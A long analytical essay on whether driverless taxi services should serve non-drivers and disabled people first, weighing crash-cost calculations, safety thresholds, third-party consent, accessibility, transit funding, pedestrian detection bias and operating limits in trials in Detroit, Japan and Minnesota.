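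One more passenger does not necessarily add the average number of empty miles. Waymo's total miles in California rose by 18% between those two quarters while its rides fell by 3%. Many cars were evidently driving with no ride assigned, and one of them could have picked up the woman with little extra driving. A small service for scattered non-drivers might have to drive 15 miles for her trip.

According to Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time empty than Uber and Lyft drivers' cars. If the same ratio applies to miles, a ride-hailing driver travels about 8.6 miles to provide a 5-mile ride.

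The table changes one or two inputs at a time. The last column compares the break-even crash cost with the human average of $0.42 a mile.

| Trip | Break-even calculation | Break-even crash cost per mile | Multiple of human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trip worth $15 | 15 ÷ 10 | $1.50 | 3.6 |
| New trip worth $60 | 60 ÷ 10 | $6.00 | 14 |
| New trip worth $3 | 3 ÷ 10 | $0.30 | 0.7 |
| New trip worth $15, needing 15 vehicle miles | 15 ÷ 15 | $1.00 | 2.4 |
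| New trip worth $15, with a $10 subsidy | (15 − 10) ÷ 10 | $0.50 | 1.2 |
| Replaces a ride-hailing trip, rider gains $3 | (3 + 8.6 × 0.42) ÷ 10 | $0.66 | 1.6 |
| Replaces a ride-hailing trip, rider gains nothing | (8.6 × 0.42) ÷ 10 | $0.36 | 0.9 |
| Replaces a 5-mile drive in the rider's own car, rider gains nothing | (5 × 0.42) ÷ 10 | $0.21 | 0.5 |

If someone leaves their own car at home and gains nothing by it, the automated vehicle they use must be twice as safe per mile as an average driver, because it drives twice as far as they would have. A trip by someone who would otherwise have stayed at home can justify a vehicle that is much less safe. This is the most precise form of the argument for serving non-drivers first, but it applies only to trips that are worth a good deal to the rider. A non-driver's trip worth $3 requires a safer vehicle than some trips that merely replace an Uber.

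### The cost of running the service

For a vehicle with a good record, the cost of the service matters much more than the cost of crashes. *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026) puts the cost of a human-driven taxi at about $3 per vehicle mile: $1.39 for the driver, $0.82 for the vehicle and the rest for regulation and the operator's margin. Ten miles would cost $30, or about $16 without the driver. Sensors and remote staff would add to that $16, which is already twenty times the $0.80 of expected crash harm.

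If the woman pays a $10 fare and a transit agency covers the other $6, her trip still has a net benefit of $8.20 (15 − 0.80 − 6). If she also needs an attendant at $20 a ride, it has a net loss of $11.80. To break even, the trip would have to be worth nearly $27 to her, no matter how safe the driving is.

Replacing paratransit can reverse this result, because K then includes the money saved. A Boston paratransit trip cost the agency $31, and the automated ride with an attendant would need a $26 subsidy, so K would be −$5. But the agency saves the full $31 only if it can run fewer vans. It saves almost nothing by taking one passenger out of a shared van that makes its round anyway.

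### Harm to riders and harm to other people

The formula adds the rider's risk to everyone else's, but she is at risk only on the miles she rides, while third parties are at risk on every mile the vehicle drives. If *r* is the expected harm to the rider per mile she rides, and *t* is the expected harm to third parties per mile the vehicle drives, the expected harm from crashes on the 5-mile trip with 10 vehicle miles is 5r + 10t.

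If r and t are equal, third parties bear two thirds of the harm. The trip breaks even when each is $1 a mile. The rider then gains $15 and bears $5 of risk, so she is $10 better off, while third parties are $10 worse off. The net benefit is zero, but it would still be in her interest to take the ride. Whether she may impose that risk on them is a question of fairness and consent, which cannot be answered by calculating the net benefit.

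USDOT's guidance treats only 10% of the crash costs of cars and other light vehicles as external, meaning that this share does not fall on the people who decide to travel. Applying the same share to driverless taxis would be a mistake, because it comes from vehicles that always have a driver aboard, and about half of Waymo's miles have nobody aboard to share the harm.

The calculation could also count the rider's risk twice. If $15 is the most she would pay for the trip knowing how likely a crash was, that figure already accounts for her own risk, and the calculation should subtract only the harm to third parties. But few passengers could judge the crash risk of a new operator, so counting the rider's harm separately is more cautious.

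### Rules that limit the risk

Governments have not based the decision on a calculation like this one alone. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission reported in *Automated Vehicles* (2022) that no respondent to their consultations had argued that social or economic benefits would justify more road injuries. The least demanding rule respondents accepted was that automated vehicles should be safer overall than human drivers.

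In the example, a vehicle that is safer than average must have a crash cost below $0.42 a mile. The expected harm over the 10 miles would then have to be less than $4.20, instead of the $15 that the sum alone would allow. A related French rule, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), would also permit a cost of exactly $0.42 a mile.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed the idea in 2017 as a "positive risk balance". *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes it as a statistical comparison with human driving that has been gaining attention over older criteria. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that the comparison should use similar roads instead of a national average, include injuries as well as deaths, and check whether pedestrians and cyclists face more risk.

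The word "balance" does not specify what to compare. If regulators compare crash costs per mile, the woman's trip passes in any vehicle with a crash cost below $0.42 a mile. If they compare total harm in the city with and without the service, her trip fails in every vehicle, because it adds risk without removing any. A service could pass the city-wide test only by replacing enough human driving to offset the harm from its new trips. At $0.08 a mile, each replaced ride-hailing trip would reduce expected harm by about $2.80 and each new trip would add $0.80, so one replaced trip would offset about three and a half new ones. A vehicle only 10% safer per mile than a human driver could not offset any new trips, because its additional empty miles would cancel the safety advantage.

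European and international rules use another phrase, "absence of unreasonable risk". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's regulation 2022/1426 both take human driving as the baseline, but only the EU text ties that baseline to the vehicle's operating domain. This difference matters for the example because $0.42 is an average over motorways, country roads and city streets. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises definitions in an earlier industry paper for giving developers too much say over which risks are acceptable.

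Britain has chosen a stricter comparison, with Parliament adopting the careful and competent human driver as a benchmark in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Of 89 respondents to the Law Commissions' earlier consultation, 24 preferred "safer than the average human driver", 22 preferred "as safe as a competent and careful driver", and most of the others suggested variations. Supporters of the average argued that a stricter standard would delay the benefits. Opponents objected that the average includes drunk and disqualified drivers, whom British courts send to prison when they kill someone. An automated vehicle that was only as safe as the average could cause the same kind of death and still meet the standard.

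The figures from Blincoe and colleagues give a rough estimate of the crash cost of careful and competent drivers. Crashes caused by alcohol account for 21% of the total harm, and without them the average falls from $0.42 to about $0.33 a mile. Crashes involving a distracted driver account for 29% and those involving speeding for 16%. Subtracting all three leaves about $0.14. That subtracts too much, because it counts some crashes twice, such as those of drunk drivers who speed, and removes some in which a careless driver hit a careful one. But it leaves in the crashes of tired and incompetent drivers. A limit between $0.14 and $0.33 a mile seems plausible, which would allow between $1.40 and $3.30 of expected harm for the woman's trip.

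Some respondents wanted a fixed safety margin. The Institute of Highway Engineers proposed at least 75% fewer casualties than human drivers on the same kinds of road, or about $0.11 a mile in the example. The research project Driverless Futures? thought many people would want the cars to be at least a hundred times safer, which would be less than half a cent a mile.

The British workplace safety principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" requires an operator to take further precautions until their cost is out of proportion to the harm they would prevent. It sets no numerical limit on risk. Suppose better dispatching software would cut the woman's trip from 10 vehicle miles to 8. This would prevent $0.84 of expected harm per trip in a vehicle as dangerous as the average driver, and $0.16 in a vehicle with an expected harm of $0.08 a mile. If the software cost 5 cents a trip,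 the operator of either vehicle would have to use it. At 50 cents, the case would be clear only for the more dangerous vehicle.

This principle pushes operators to keep improving a vehicle that is already safer than human drivers, which a fixed threshold does not. But an operator with a dangerous vehicle and no affordable way to improve it could say that it had done everything practicable, so the principle works best alongside a maximum level of risk. Waiting another year is also a precaution, but for a vehicle with expected harm of $0.30 a mile, it would give up $15 of benefit to avoid $3 of harm on each of the woman's trips.

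| Rule | Highest crash cost per mile | Expected harm allowed on the $15 trip |
|---|---|---|
| Positive net benefit only | $1.50 | $15.00 |
| Safer than average, or positive risk balance per mile | $0.42 | $4.20 |
| Positive risk balance across the city, for this trip alone | none allowed | none allowed |
| Careful and competent driver | roughly $0.14 to $0.33 | roughly $1.40 to $3.30 |
| 75% safer than average | $0.11 | $1.05 |
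| As low as reasonably practicable | no fixed limit | depends on the cost of further precautions |

A safety threshold can be stricter or looser than the net-benefit sum, depending on the vehicle and the trip. A vehicle with a crash cost of $0.60 a mile would fail every numerical threshold in the table, even though the woman's trip in it would have a net benefit of $9. A vehicle at $0.30 a mile would pass the average-driver test, but a new trip worth $2 would do $1 more harm than good. It makes sense to use the threshold to decide which vehicles may run and the sum to decide which trips come first when there are too few vehicles. The choice of rule matters little for Waymo in its established cities, where its crash cost of about $0.08 a mile meets almost all the numerical thresholds.

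It matters more for an operator with no record. Suppose experts think there is an 80% chance that its vehicles cost $0.10 a mile in crashes and a 20% chance that they cost $2.00. At the average of $0.48, the vehicles narrowly fail the average-driver test, while the woman's trip has an expected net benefit of $10.20. But each trip would have a net benefit of $14 if crashes cost $0.10 a mile and a net loss of $5 if they cost $2.00.

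A small trial could distinguish the dangerous vehicle from the safe one fairly quickly. If injury crashes rise in proportion to crash cost, starting from the human rate of 1.49 per million miles, twenty cars would have about five injury crashes a year if the vehicle is dangerous and about one every four years if it is safe. A rule that ended the service after a second injury crash within the year would stop the dangerous vehicle about 97% of the time and wrongly stop the safe one about 3% of the time. This evidence would depend on people being hurt in those first two crashes, and some of them might never have chosen to ride.

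## Who takes the risk, who gains, and who has agreed to it

A net-benefit calculation lets a passenger's gain cancel out harm to a cyclist, but the cyclist may ask why she should bear the risk of someone else's trip. Serving non-drivers first therefore needs a moral argument as well as a favourable total. It can take this form:

1. Non-drivers gain more from an automated ride, on average, than people who can drive.
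2. Non-drivers have the fewest other ways to travel.
3. While there are too few automated rides for everyone, they should go where they do the most good, or to the people who are worst off.
4. Operators should therefore serve non-drivers first.

Martínez-Buelvas, Rakotonirainy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 drivers and pedestrians around Brisbane for *Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Transport Injustices*. One pedestrian wanted automated vehicles to go to the people who need them most, such as those with impaired sight, but expected rich people to get them instead.

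### Need, alternatives and scarcity

Non-drivers probably gain more on average, because more of their rides are trips they would not otherwise have made. But being unable to drive is only a rough sign of need. A driver whose car won't start on the morning of a funeral would gain more from a ride than a blind man going out for coffee. Ranking individual trips would be fairer in principle, but the operator would have to ask people why they were travelling, and they could lie. A backup service partly avoids this, because the operator can check whether a van failed to come or a station lift is broken.

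Non-drivers have fewer alternatives in some places than in others. Browning (2026), in *Black cabs fill public transport gap for UK wheelchair users*, reports a survey of 1,000 people in Britain who use a wheelchair or know someone who does. Of the 334 aged 16 to 24, 40% had turned to black cabs because of problems such as broken lifts and ramps. Across all ages, 37% had done so because crowding blocked the wheelchair spaces on buses and trains. The taxi app Freenow commissioned the survey and wants more public money for London's accessible cabs, so it had a reason to stress how much people rely on them. Still, these wheelchair users already have a backup service with human drivers.

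Automated vehicles often cannot carry the people with the fewest alternatives. A wheelchair user in a town without accessible taxis has a stronger claim to a driverless taxi than a blind office worker in San Francisco who can call an Uber, but only the office worker can get into most of them. The vehicles on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible either, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). An operator whose vehicles wheelchair users cannot board cannot say it is serving the people in greatest need.

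Doing the most good can also conflict with helping the worst off. The last section put the cost of a 5-mile ride at $16 and of an attendant at $20 more, so $144 would buy nine rides for a blind woman who travels alone or four for a man with dementia who needs an attendant. If each ride brings the same benefit, the nine rides do more good, but the man may be worse off than the woman. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, would choose his four rides only if they gave his benefits more than 2.25 times the weight of hers.

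Giving non-drivers priority also achieves little where rides are not scarce. In California nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger, so priority would rarely get non-drivers a ride they could not get without it. The miles that regulators allow may be scarcer than cars, however. If a regulator limits how many miles an unproven vehicle may drive, there is good reason to use those miles for the trips that matter most. The case for priority is therefore strongest for new operators, whose vehicles have the least evidence of safety.

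Bustamante Donas (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, appeals to a right to mobility and wants technology to make that right practical rather than theoretical. Such a right would entitle a blind woman to some usable way of getting around, which need not be automated. A good paratransit service might satisfy it.

### People who never booked a ride

A passenger can read a warning and decline the ride, but a pedestrian crossing in front of the car cannot opt out. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, argue that testing automated vehicles on public roads is in effect an experiment on everyone nearby. They apply the three principles of the Belmont Report, the basis of American rules for research on human subjects. Respect for persons normally requires informed consent, which no company could get from everyone its cars might encounter. Beneficence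 requires researchers to minimise risk and pursue only research that does more good than harm. Justice requires a fair division of burdens and benefits, but in road testing the public bears the risk while the company gains most of the knowledge.

Medical researchers face a similar problem in emergencies, when they cannot ask an unconscious patient to join a trial of a new device. American rules allow an ethics board to approve such a trial without individual consent, but the researchers must consult the community beforehand and publish the results afterwards. Goedicke and colleagues think that approval by a public authority can serve much the same purpose for road tests, provided that companies share enough data for the authority to know what it is approving.

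The comparison with emergency medical trials is weak because the rules for those trials also require that they have the potential to directly benefit the patients in them. A pedestrian gets such a benefit from a stranger's ride only if the automated vehicle replaces a more dangerous driver, and a new trip does not replace any driver. New trips, which help non-drivers most, are therefore the hardest to justify to people outside the car.

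Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, rejects the idea that people have a right to refuse every risk that others impose on them. Whenever he drives, he exposes each pedestrian he passes to a tiny risk of death, and none of them has a right to be asked first. Such vetoes could also conflict. If Steel's driving slightly endangered a pedestrian, but his staying at home made his floor slightly more likely to collapse on a neighbour, the pedestrian could forbid him to drive and the neighbour could forbid him to stay at home. Steel thinks that a community has a right to set the rules, but that in a democracy it already exercises this right through its laws. He is writing about medical research, but the argument applies at least as well to roads.

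A small fleet would add very little to anyone's risk. Americans drive about 9,700 miles a year per person, so a city of 500,000 people has nearly 5 billion miles of traffic a year. The twenty-car fleet from the earlier examples would add 730,000 miles, or 0.015%. Even if its cars were 3.5 times as dangerous as the average driver, they would raise the city's crash harm by about 0.05%.

One drunk driver hardly changes a city's total either, but the law forbids drunk driving because of how dangerous each journey is. Steel's argument therefore supports automated vehicles only if they meet the standard a community sets for its roads, however few there are.

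It also matters which community sets the rules. The British government decides who may test automated vehicles in London, and Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, has no say. The government also grants permits for driverless passenger services, but only with TfL's consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants TfL to have full control. In a YouGov survey for the London Assembly, 42% of Londoners opposed the introduction of driverless taxis. A permit could still be legitimate despite this opposition, since democracies allow many things that large minorities dislike. But majorities can overlook the people most at risk. Steel recommends focusing extra consultation on cases where representative democracy works worst, which here could mean consulting disabled pedestrians.

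jefftk (2019), in *Experiments and Consent*, a blog post about Uber's road tests, replies that most fields outside medicine and academia experiment on people without their consent. This is true of websites, for example, but a redesigned web page is unlikely to kill anybody.

*Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) proposes applying three rules from medicine to road testing. Companies should tell people that they are part of an experiment and what the risks are, keep existing safeguards in place, and report harm more fully. Uber broke the second rule by switching off the built-in emergency braking on a Volvo to test its own software, and the car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018. For a limited service, the same rule could also mean that people keep their place on paratransit if they try an automated ride.

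### The comparison with unapproved drugs

Seriously ill patients can sometimes take a drug before regulators have approved it. American rules on "expanded access" allow this if the patient has no satisfactory alternative, the possible benefit justifies the risk, and the treatment will not interfere with trials of the drug. Non-drivers also have few alternatives and a lot to gain, and a limited service would help produce the safety evidence.

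But a patient who takes an unproven cancer drug bears nearly all the risk, whereas third parties could bear two thirds of the expected harm from an automated trip, as in the last section's example. Trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers are a closer comparison, because the volunteers might infect other people. Steel quotes a report on proposed Zika trials of this kind, according to which risks to third parties would be reasonable only if researchers could reduce them to "near-zero". Ordinary driving might not meet that standard, so it would be odd to apply it only to automated vehicles.

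Alternatives are also easier to provide in transport than in medicine. Some diseases have no proven treatment, but a city can often pay for a taxi, which would cost about $30 for the 5-mile trip in the earlier example. If the city considers the trip important enough to justify an unproven vehicle, it should first consider paying that fare. The drug comparison fits best where there are no suitable taxis or drivers to pay for.

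The comparison works better for the rider's own risk. According to *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, guidelines limit the research risks that even consenting adults may take, sometimes by comparing them with the risks of firefighting or living organ donation. Firefighters and organ donors take risks for others, whereas a rider takes one mainly for her own benefit, which gives her a stronger claim to decide for herself. A man with advanced dementia may be unable to make that decision, and whoever makes it for him should accept less risk than he would have been entitled to accept for himself.

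### Offers that are hard to refuse

Consent also means less when someone has little choice. *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* describes offers that people arguably should not make even to competent adults, including those that attract people who are desperate or have no alternatives. A man who is about to lose his job because the paratransit van is often late may accept a vehicle that most people would refuse. His rides would give the operator test miles and a sympathetic example to show regulators.

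Withdrawing the offer would leave him worse off by his own judgement. That is a good reason not to ban the service, but it doesn't make the terms fair. If a landlord triples the rent after a flood, people may be better off paying it than having nowhere to live, but the rent is still unfair.

The exploitation objection is much weaker if the vehicle must meet the same safety standard whoever is riding in it, so that non-drivers get the same vehicle sooner rather than a more dangerous one. The net-benefit calculation would justify a more dangerous vehicle for non-drivers because their trips are worth more. Their lack of alternatives would then become a reason to expose them, and everyone around them, to extra risk.

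An operator could instead carry only people with other ways to travel until the vehicle was proven, then give non-drivers priority, much as drug developers often begin with healthy volunteers. But if twenty cars made a total of 200 trips a day, non-drivers would lose 73,000 trips in a year's delay, worth about $1.1 million at $15 each. Third parties would bear the same risk for trips that mattered less. The rule would also stop a blind adult from taking a risk that a sighted adult could take. Opening the first rides to both groups would be better, because non-drivers would be neither excluded nor the only test subjects.

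Companies can also exploit disabled people's support without providing them with transport. Rua-Mae Williams, who studies technology and disability at Purdue University, told Giles that people answer criticism of such systems by claiming the systems will save disabled people. Williams calls this the "disability diversion". Disability Scoop's *Disability Advocates See Opportunity In Self-Driving Cars* reports a possible example from 2016. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, cited disabled people's support when he complained to a Senate committee about draft Californian rules that excluded fully driverless cars. Ten years later, Waymo still uses human drivers for passengers who have to stay in their wheelchairs.

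In the same article, the transport researcher Steven Shladover said that the disabled community had been "seriously misled" about how soon automated vehicles would take them wherever they wanted. Blind people in several cities can now ride alone, so he was too pessimistic about them, but his warning still holds for many wheelchair users.

### Separate services and the London campaign

Parnell Diggs, a board member of the National Federation of the Blind, told Disability Scoop that blind people wanted to be in the "same class of consumers" as people already on the roads. He wanted manufacturers to build access into the original designs, not offer it only in special models. A service reserved for non-drivers would put them in a separate class, and could give an operator an excuse to leave ramps out of its general fleet, on the grounds that disabled people had their own service.

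Many wheelchair users already get a separate service, in which companies arrange human-driven rides for them instead. Kelsey Maurine Brickl, who uses a powered wheelchair, told Fitzgerald that these rides can cost more and take longer to arrive. She petitioned Nevada's transport authority in August 2026, days after it allowed Waymo to run 1,000 driverless cars around Las Vegas, and wants it to halt Waymo's expansion if the company does not comply with the law. But Fitzgerald reports that fleets accessible by default are years away, partly because the batteries under the floors of electric cars get in the way of ramps. Until then, a separate service with a good van and a trained attendant may be more useful than a promise of equal access, but it should not be a reason to delay the accessible fleet.

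Blind people have generally been more favourable towards automated vehicles. Cardenas and Harrison (2026) welcome them in *For blind riders, accessibility begins before a vehicle arrives* because they have no driver who could turn away a blind passenger or a guide dog. Bustamante Donas cites a 2020 survey in which 89% of blind and partially sighted people viewed automated vehicles positively and more than 90% were interested in owning one. About a quarter worried that the law would stop them from using one. These respondents seem to want ordinary access more than special treatment.

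London campaigners had mixed views when Giles wrote about the city's trials at the end of August 2026. Rensa Gaunt of Inclusion London, a disability rights organisation, said that an end to guide dog refusals was "an exciting prospect". But she feared that passengers would lose drivers' help with finding the taxi, carrying luggage and using the ramp. She said train operators had already cut staff to save money. Williams doubted that a driverless taxi would be guaranteed to accept a guide dog. Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer whose work deals with disability, had visited driverless research labs in Bristol and was surprised by how little thought researchers there had given to getting a wheelchair into the vehicle. He wanted the government to make accessibility compulsory.

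Uber began offering rides in Wayve's 15 cars on 3 September. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars' private hire licences require a safety driver, and that nobody had yet used the permit route for driverless vehicles that Britain created in May. London therefore still has time to decide what should replace the help a driver gives passengers. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee said it had heard no convincing plans to protect passengers during an assault, a medical emergency or coercion.

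### Money and riders for public transport

Williams told Giles that the real problem was the lack of accessible public transport, and that driverless cars seem to help disabled people only because society has "made other choices that are wrong". But Williams also pointed out that some people would need a taxi to reach even a good bus or train service, and Wilk said that taxis are essential in London when the buses fail.

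Automated taxis could make buses and trains worse by taking their passengers. According to studies that Fitzgerald cites, about half of trips with companies such as Waymo and Uber replace more sustainable travel, often by public transport. Waymo gave about 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026. If a quarter of them replaced a trip with a $2 fare, transit agencies lost about $750,000 that month.

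A small service for non-drivers would take much less fare revenue from transit agencies. Twenty cars making 73,000 trips a year would cost agencies $73,000 in fares if half the riders would otherwise have paid $2 for a bus or train. A subsidy of $6 a ride would cost $438,000, and an agency might cut a bus route to pay for it. The London Assembly's *Accessibility and Inclusion in Transport Planning* (2026) warns that budget decisions are already leading to cuts in the city's accessible buses, on which many people with few other options rely. Cancelling one route could leave more non-drivers without transport than the twenty cars would carry.

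A service that took people to the station, or ran when the station's lift was broken, would support public transport. The London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (3 December 2026) calls on the Mayor and TfL to research a model led by public transport. Separate funding would also help by keeping automated rides from competing with buses for the same budget.

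### Whether the cars recognise disabled pedestrians

A service that helps disabled passengers could endanger disabled pedestrians if its driving system recognises them less reliably. Wilk told Giles that driverless cars often mistake wheelchairs for bicycles. Driving systems use an object's category to predict its movement. A cyclist usually continues along the road, but a wheelchair user may cross it slowly or turn on the spot. Misclassification contributed to the death of Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Millar and Heppner write that Uber's software detected her but failed to classify her as a pedestrian, and the car did not brake.

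*Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022), a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, describes a researcher's informal test of a driving model using images of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should drive on through the junction, where it would have hit her. Moura calls this evidence anecdotal, and the test involved only one model and one person. Many automated vehicles also use radar and laser sensors, which can detect an obstacle without identifying it, although Herzberg's death shows that detecting someone does not always prevent a collision.

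Larger studies have found bias against other groups. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of images and found that they performed significantly worse on children. Overall, they performed about equally on light and dark skin, although Moura cites earlier research that found standard models more precise for lighter skin. *Bias Behind the Wheel* did not cover disability. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examined how pose and hidden joints, such as hips or ankles, affect detection. A wheelchair changes a person's pose and can hide those joints, so it could plausibly make the person harder to detect, but this would need direct testing.

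Waymo's crash record cannot show whether its cars are safer than human drivers around wheelchair users. Its cars injured 7 pedestrians over a distance in which human drivers would have injured about 93. If wheelchair users made up 1% of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure, human drivers would have injured about one wheelchair user over that distance. Waymo's cars would also be expected to injure about one if they were no safer around wheelchair users, and that would hardly affect the overall figure. Tests on a closed track with wheelchairs, canes and guide dogs would provide much more information.

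A limited service might also meet disabled pedestrians more often than a general one, because it would make many trips to hospitals, day centres and sheltered housing, and its own passengers would become pedestrians when they got out. Bustamante Donas adds that high kerbs and other barriers can force disabled people to cross in places the software does not predict, and that they may take longer to cross.

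Moura recommends training and testing the systems on a wider range of disabled people and involving disabled people in outside audits. Collecting images of them could expose their disabilities to others who might discriminate against them. Moura therefore wants strong data protection, but does not want companies to substitute artificial images for better data about real people.

### Which forms of the service survive

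The objections affect the four forms of limited service differently. The table assumes that every vehicle meets the same safety standard as one open to the general public.

| Objection | Only for non-drivers | Priority in a general service | Backup service | Assistive service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third parties have not agreed | Mostly new trips, so they gain little | Safer replaced trips can offset new ones | Mostly new trips, but few | Often replaces a paratransit trip |
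| Exploits people with few alternatives | Serious, as they are the only test subjects | Weak, as everyone uses the same cars | Moderate, as riders have no other ride that day | Serious for riders who cannot judge the risk |
| Segregates disabled people | Serious | Weak | Weak if the general service is also open to them | Moderate, less if they can choose it freely |
| Weakens public transport | Small unless subsidies come from bus budgets | Potentially large | Small | Serious if it displaces paratransit |

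Priority within a general service is the easiest option to defend, although it may draw the most passengers from buses and trains. A backup service avoids much of that problem and can also be defended well against the objection that it segregates its riders. An assistive service is defensible if riders can keep their existing paratransit and a suitable person can decide for those who cannot decide for themselves. A service only for non-drivers is the hardest to defend where a general service could operate. It makes more sense in a rural area with no accessible taxis to subsidise and too few passengers for a general fleet.

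The riders' greater need for the trips does not justify a lower safety standard in any of the four forms. A lower standard would take advantage of their lack of alternatives and impose the extra danger on people who had not agreed to it. No choice of passengers protects a wheelchair user whom the car misidentifies as a bicycle, so operators should test for this error before they carry anyone.

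## Where, when and for whom a limited service should run

An operator that gives non-drivers priority, or offers its cars as a backup, still has to decide where the cars go, how fast, in what weather and at what hours. Japanese law requires Level 3 and Level 4 systems to have set conditions on location, weather, speed and other factors, according to *Autonomous Vehicles An Overview of the Current Situation in Japan* (2025), a guide by the law firm City-Yuwa. Such limits make an unproven vehicle safer by keeping it out of situations it may handle badly, but they also rule out trips, often the ones that non-drivers find hardest to make any other way.

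### What each limit prevents

| Limit | Hazards it reduces | Trips it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Small area | Unfamiliar roads, long waits for rescue | Visits to relatives or specialists in other towns |
| Fixed route | Junctions and turns that engineers have not checked | Any trip that does not start and end near a stop |
| Low speed | Hard impacts, long braking distances | Long trips, and trips on fast roads |
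| Dry weather only | Confused sensors, skidding | Trips in rain and snow, when walking is hardest |
| Daytime only | Darkness, more drunk drivers | Shift work, evening visits, late returns from hospital |
| Quiet roads only | Fast traffic, complicated junctions | Trips to shops and clinics on main roads |

The trade-off is clearest for speed. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so under firm braking (0.4 g) a vehicle stops in about 3 metres from 18 km/h and about 16 metres from 40 km/h. The faster vehicle also carries nearly five times as much energy into a crash. But a five-mile trip takes 27 minutes at 18 km/h, compared with 12 minutes at 40 km/h, and other drivers may take risks to overtake the slower vehicle.

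Several mild limits can combine into a severe one. If the service area covers 60% of the trips a rider wants to make, the operating hours cover 60% of those, and the weather rule allows 70% of the trips that remain, the rider can make only about a quarter of the original trips.

### A hospital route or a whole city

A slow shuttle on a fixed route between housing for older people and a hospital is about the most cautious service that would still be useful. One such shuttle in the Detroit area linked two residential communities with a medical centre for 13 weeks early in the Covid-19 pandemic (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024, *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations*). It ran five days a week, in daylight and dry weather, at no more than 18 km/h.

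Suppose a similar shuttle serves a hospital two miles from the housing. The four-mile round trip takes about half an hour with stops, and 16 trips a day add up to 64 miles. With 45 passengers a day, the most that Detroit's shuttle could carry under its Covid rules, the vehicle drives 1.4 miles per passenger. With five passengers a day, it drives nearly 13 miles per passenger, because it has to keep to its timetable even when empty.

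An on-demand service drives only when somebody books, but it also has to drive to pick them up. In 2024, goMARTI, a free service in the small town of Grand Rapids, Minnesota, drove about 8.8 miles per passenger, according to figures from the state's transport department (MnDOT, 2025). The hospital shuttle would therefore expose third parties to fewer miles per passenger than goMARTI if it carried more than about seven people a day. An on-demand service across a large city would probably drive more miles per passenger than goMARTI, which would favour the shuttle further.

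Engineers can also test a fixed route much more thoroughly than a whole city. If the route has eight junctions, a thousand trial round trips would take the shuttle through each one 2,000 times in 4,000 miles. Testing a fleet as often at each of a city's 5,000 junctions would take 10 million crossings, or 2 million miles at five junctions a mile.

The on-demand service is better than the fixed route at taking people where they want to go. MnDOT found that goMARTI's passengers used it most for errands, leisure, work and health care, and a hospital route serves mainly health care trips. The fixed route makes most sense where many people live near one stop and often go to the same place. An operator could later add a stop at a supermarket, after testing the vehicles at the new junctions along the way.

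Even on its fixed route, Detroit's shuttle depended on a safety operator. It could not steer around a parked car, so it waited until the car moved or the operator took over. At some junctions the operator had to tell it when to go. It mistook steam from manholes for an obstacle and braked hard when it lost its positioning signal. One emergency stop slightly injured a passenger who was standing and holding on. A low top speed protects people in the road more reliably than it protects a frail person standing in the aisle, so a service like this should require everyone to sit and wear a seat belt.

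### What happened in Japan and Minnesota

| | Detroit area | Eiheiji, Japan | Grand Rapids, Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Fixed route to a medical centre | 2 km path, weekends and holidays | On demand between about 70 stops |
| Top speed | 18 km/h | 12 km/h | At or near the speed limit |
| Who supervised | Operator on board | One remote monitor for up to three carts | Operator in the driver's seat |
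| Passengers | About 1,500 in 13 weeks | 1,348 in nearly a year | 18,698 in 27 months |
| Outcome | Ended early as winter began | Stopped for five months after a collision, then resumed | Expanded in 2025 |

Only Eiheiji's service ran without an operator on board. The Japan Times (2023) reported that it was Japan's first Level 4 passenger service, using seven-seat electric carts on part of a walking trail. In October 2023 a cart hit the pedal of a parked bicycle that its camera failed to recognise. Nobody on board was hurt, but the service did not resume until March 2024, after engineers had improved the carts' vision (Arab News, *Problems found in 1st year of level 4 self-driving service in Japan*, 2024).

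The limits on the Eiheiji service ruled out nearly every trip a non-driver would need. The carts could not cross junctions, for technical and legal reasons, and most passengers were tourists. One resident said it would be good if the route reached supermarkets and hospitals. The 100 yen fare fell far short of covering the operating costs.

A cart in the village of Kamikoani came closer to meeting older residents' needs. It had the same top speed of 12 km/h, but offered on-demand as well as scheduled trips on three routes of 2 to 4 km. SIP-adus, a Japanese government research programme on automated driving, lists older people's travel among its purposes.

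Fukui City, in the same prefecture as Eiheiji, scheduled a four-week trial of a faster vehicle from 31 October 2026, under its plan for introducing automated buses, *ふくい自動運転導入プロジェクト*. The trial uses one 16-seat bus that can reach 40 km/h. The bus takes 40 minutes to go round a 6.1 km loop, an average of 9 km/h, so a higher top speed may save passengers little time on a route with many stops. The project's budget for the year is 82 million yen, or about 96,000 yen per kilometre of scheduled service at five trips a day, though much of the money presumably pays for preparing the Level 4 service that the city plans for fiscal 2027.

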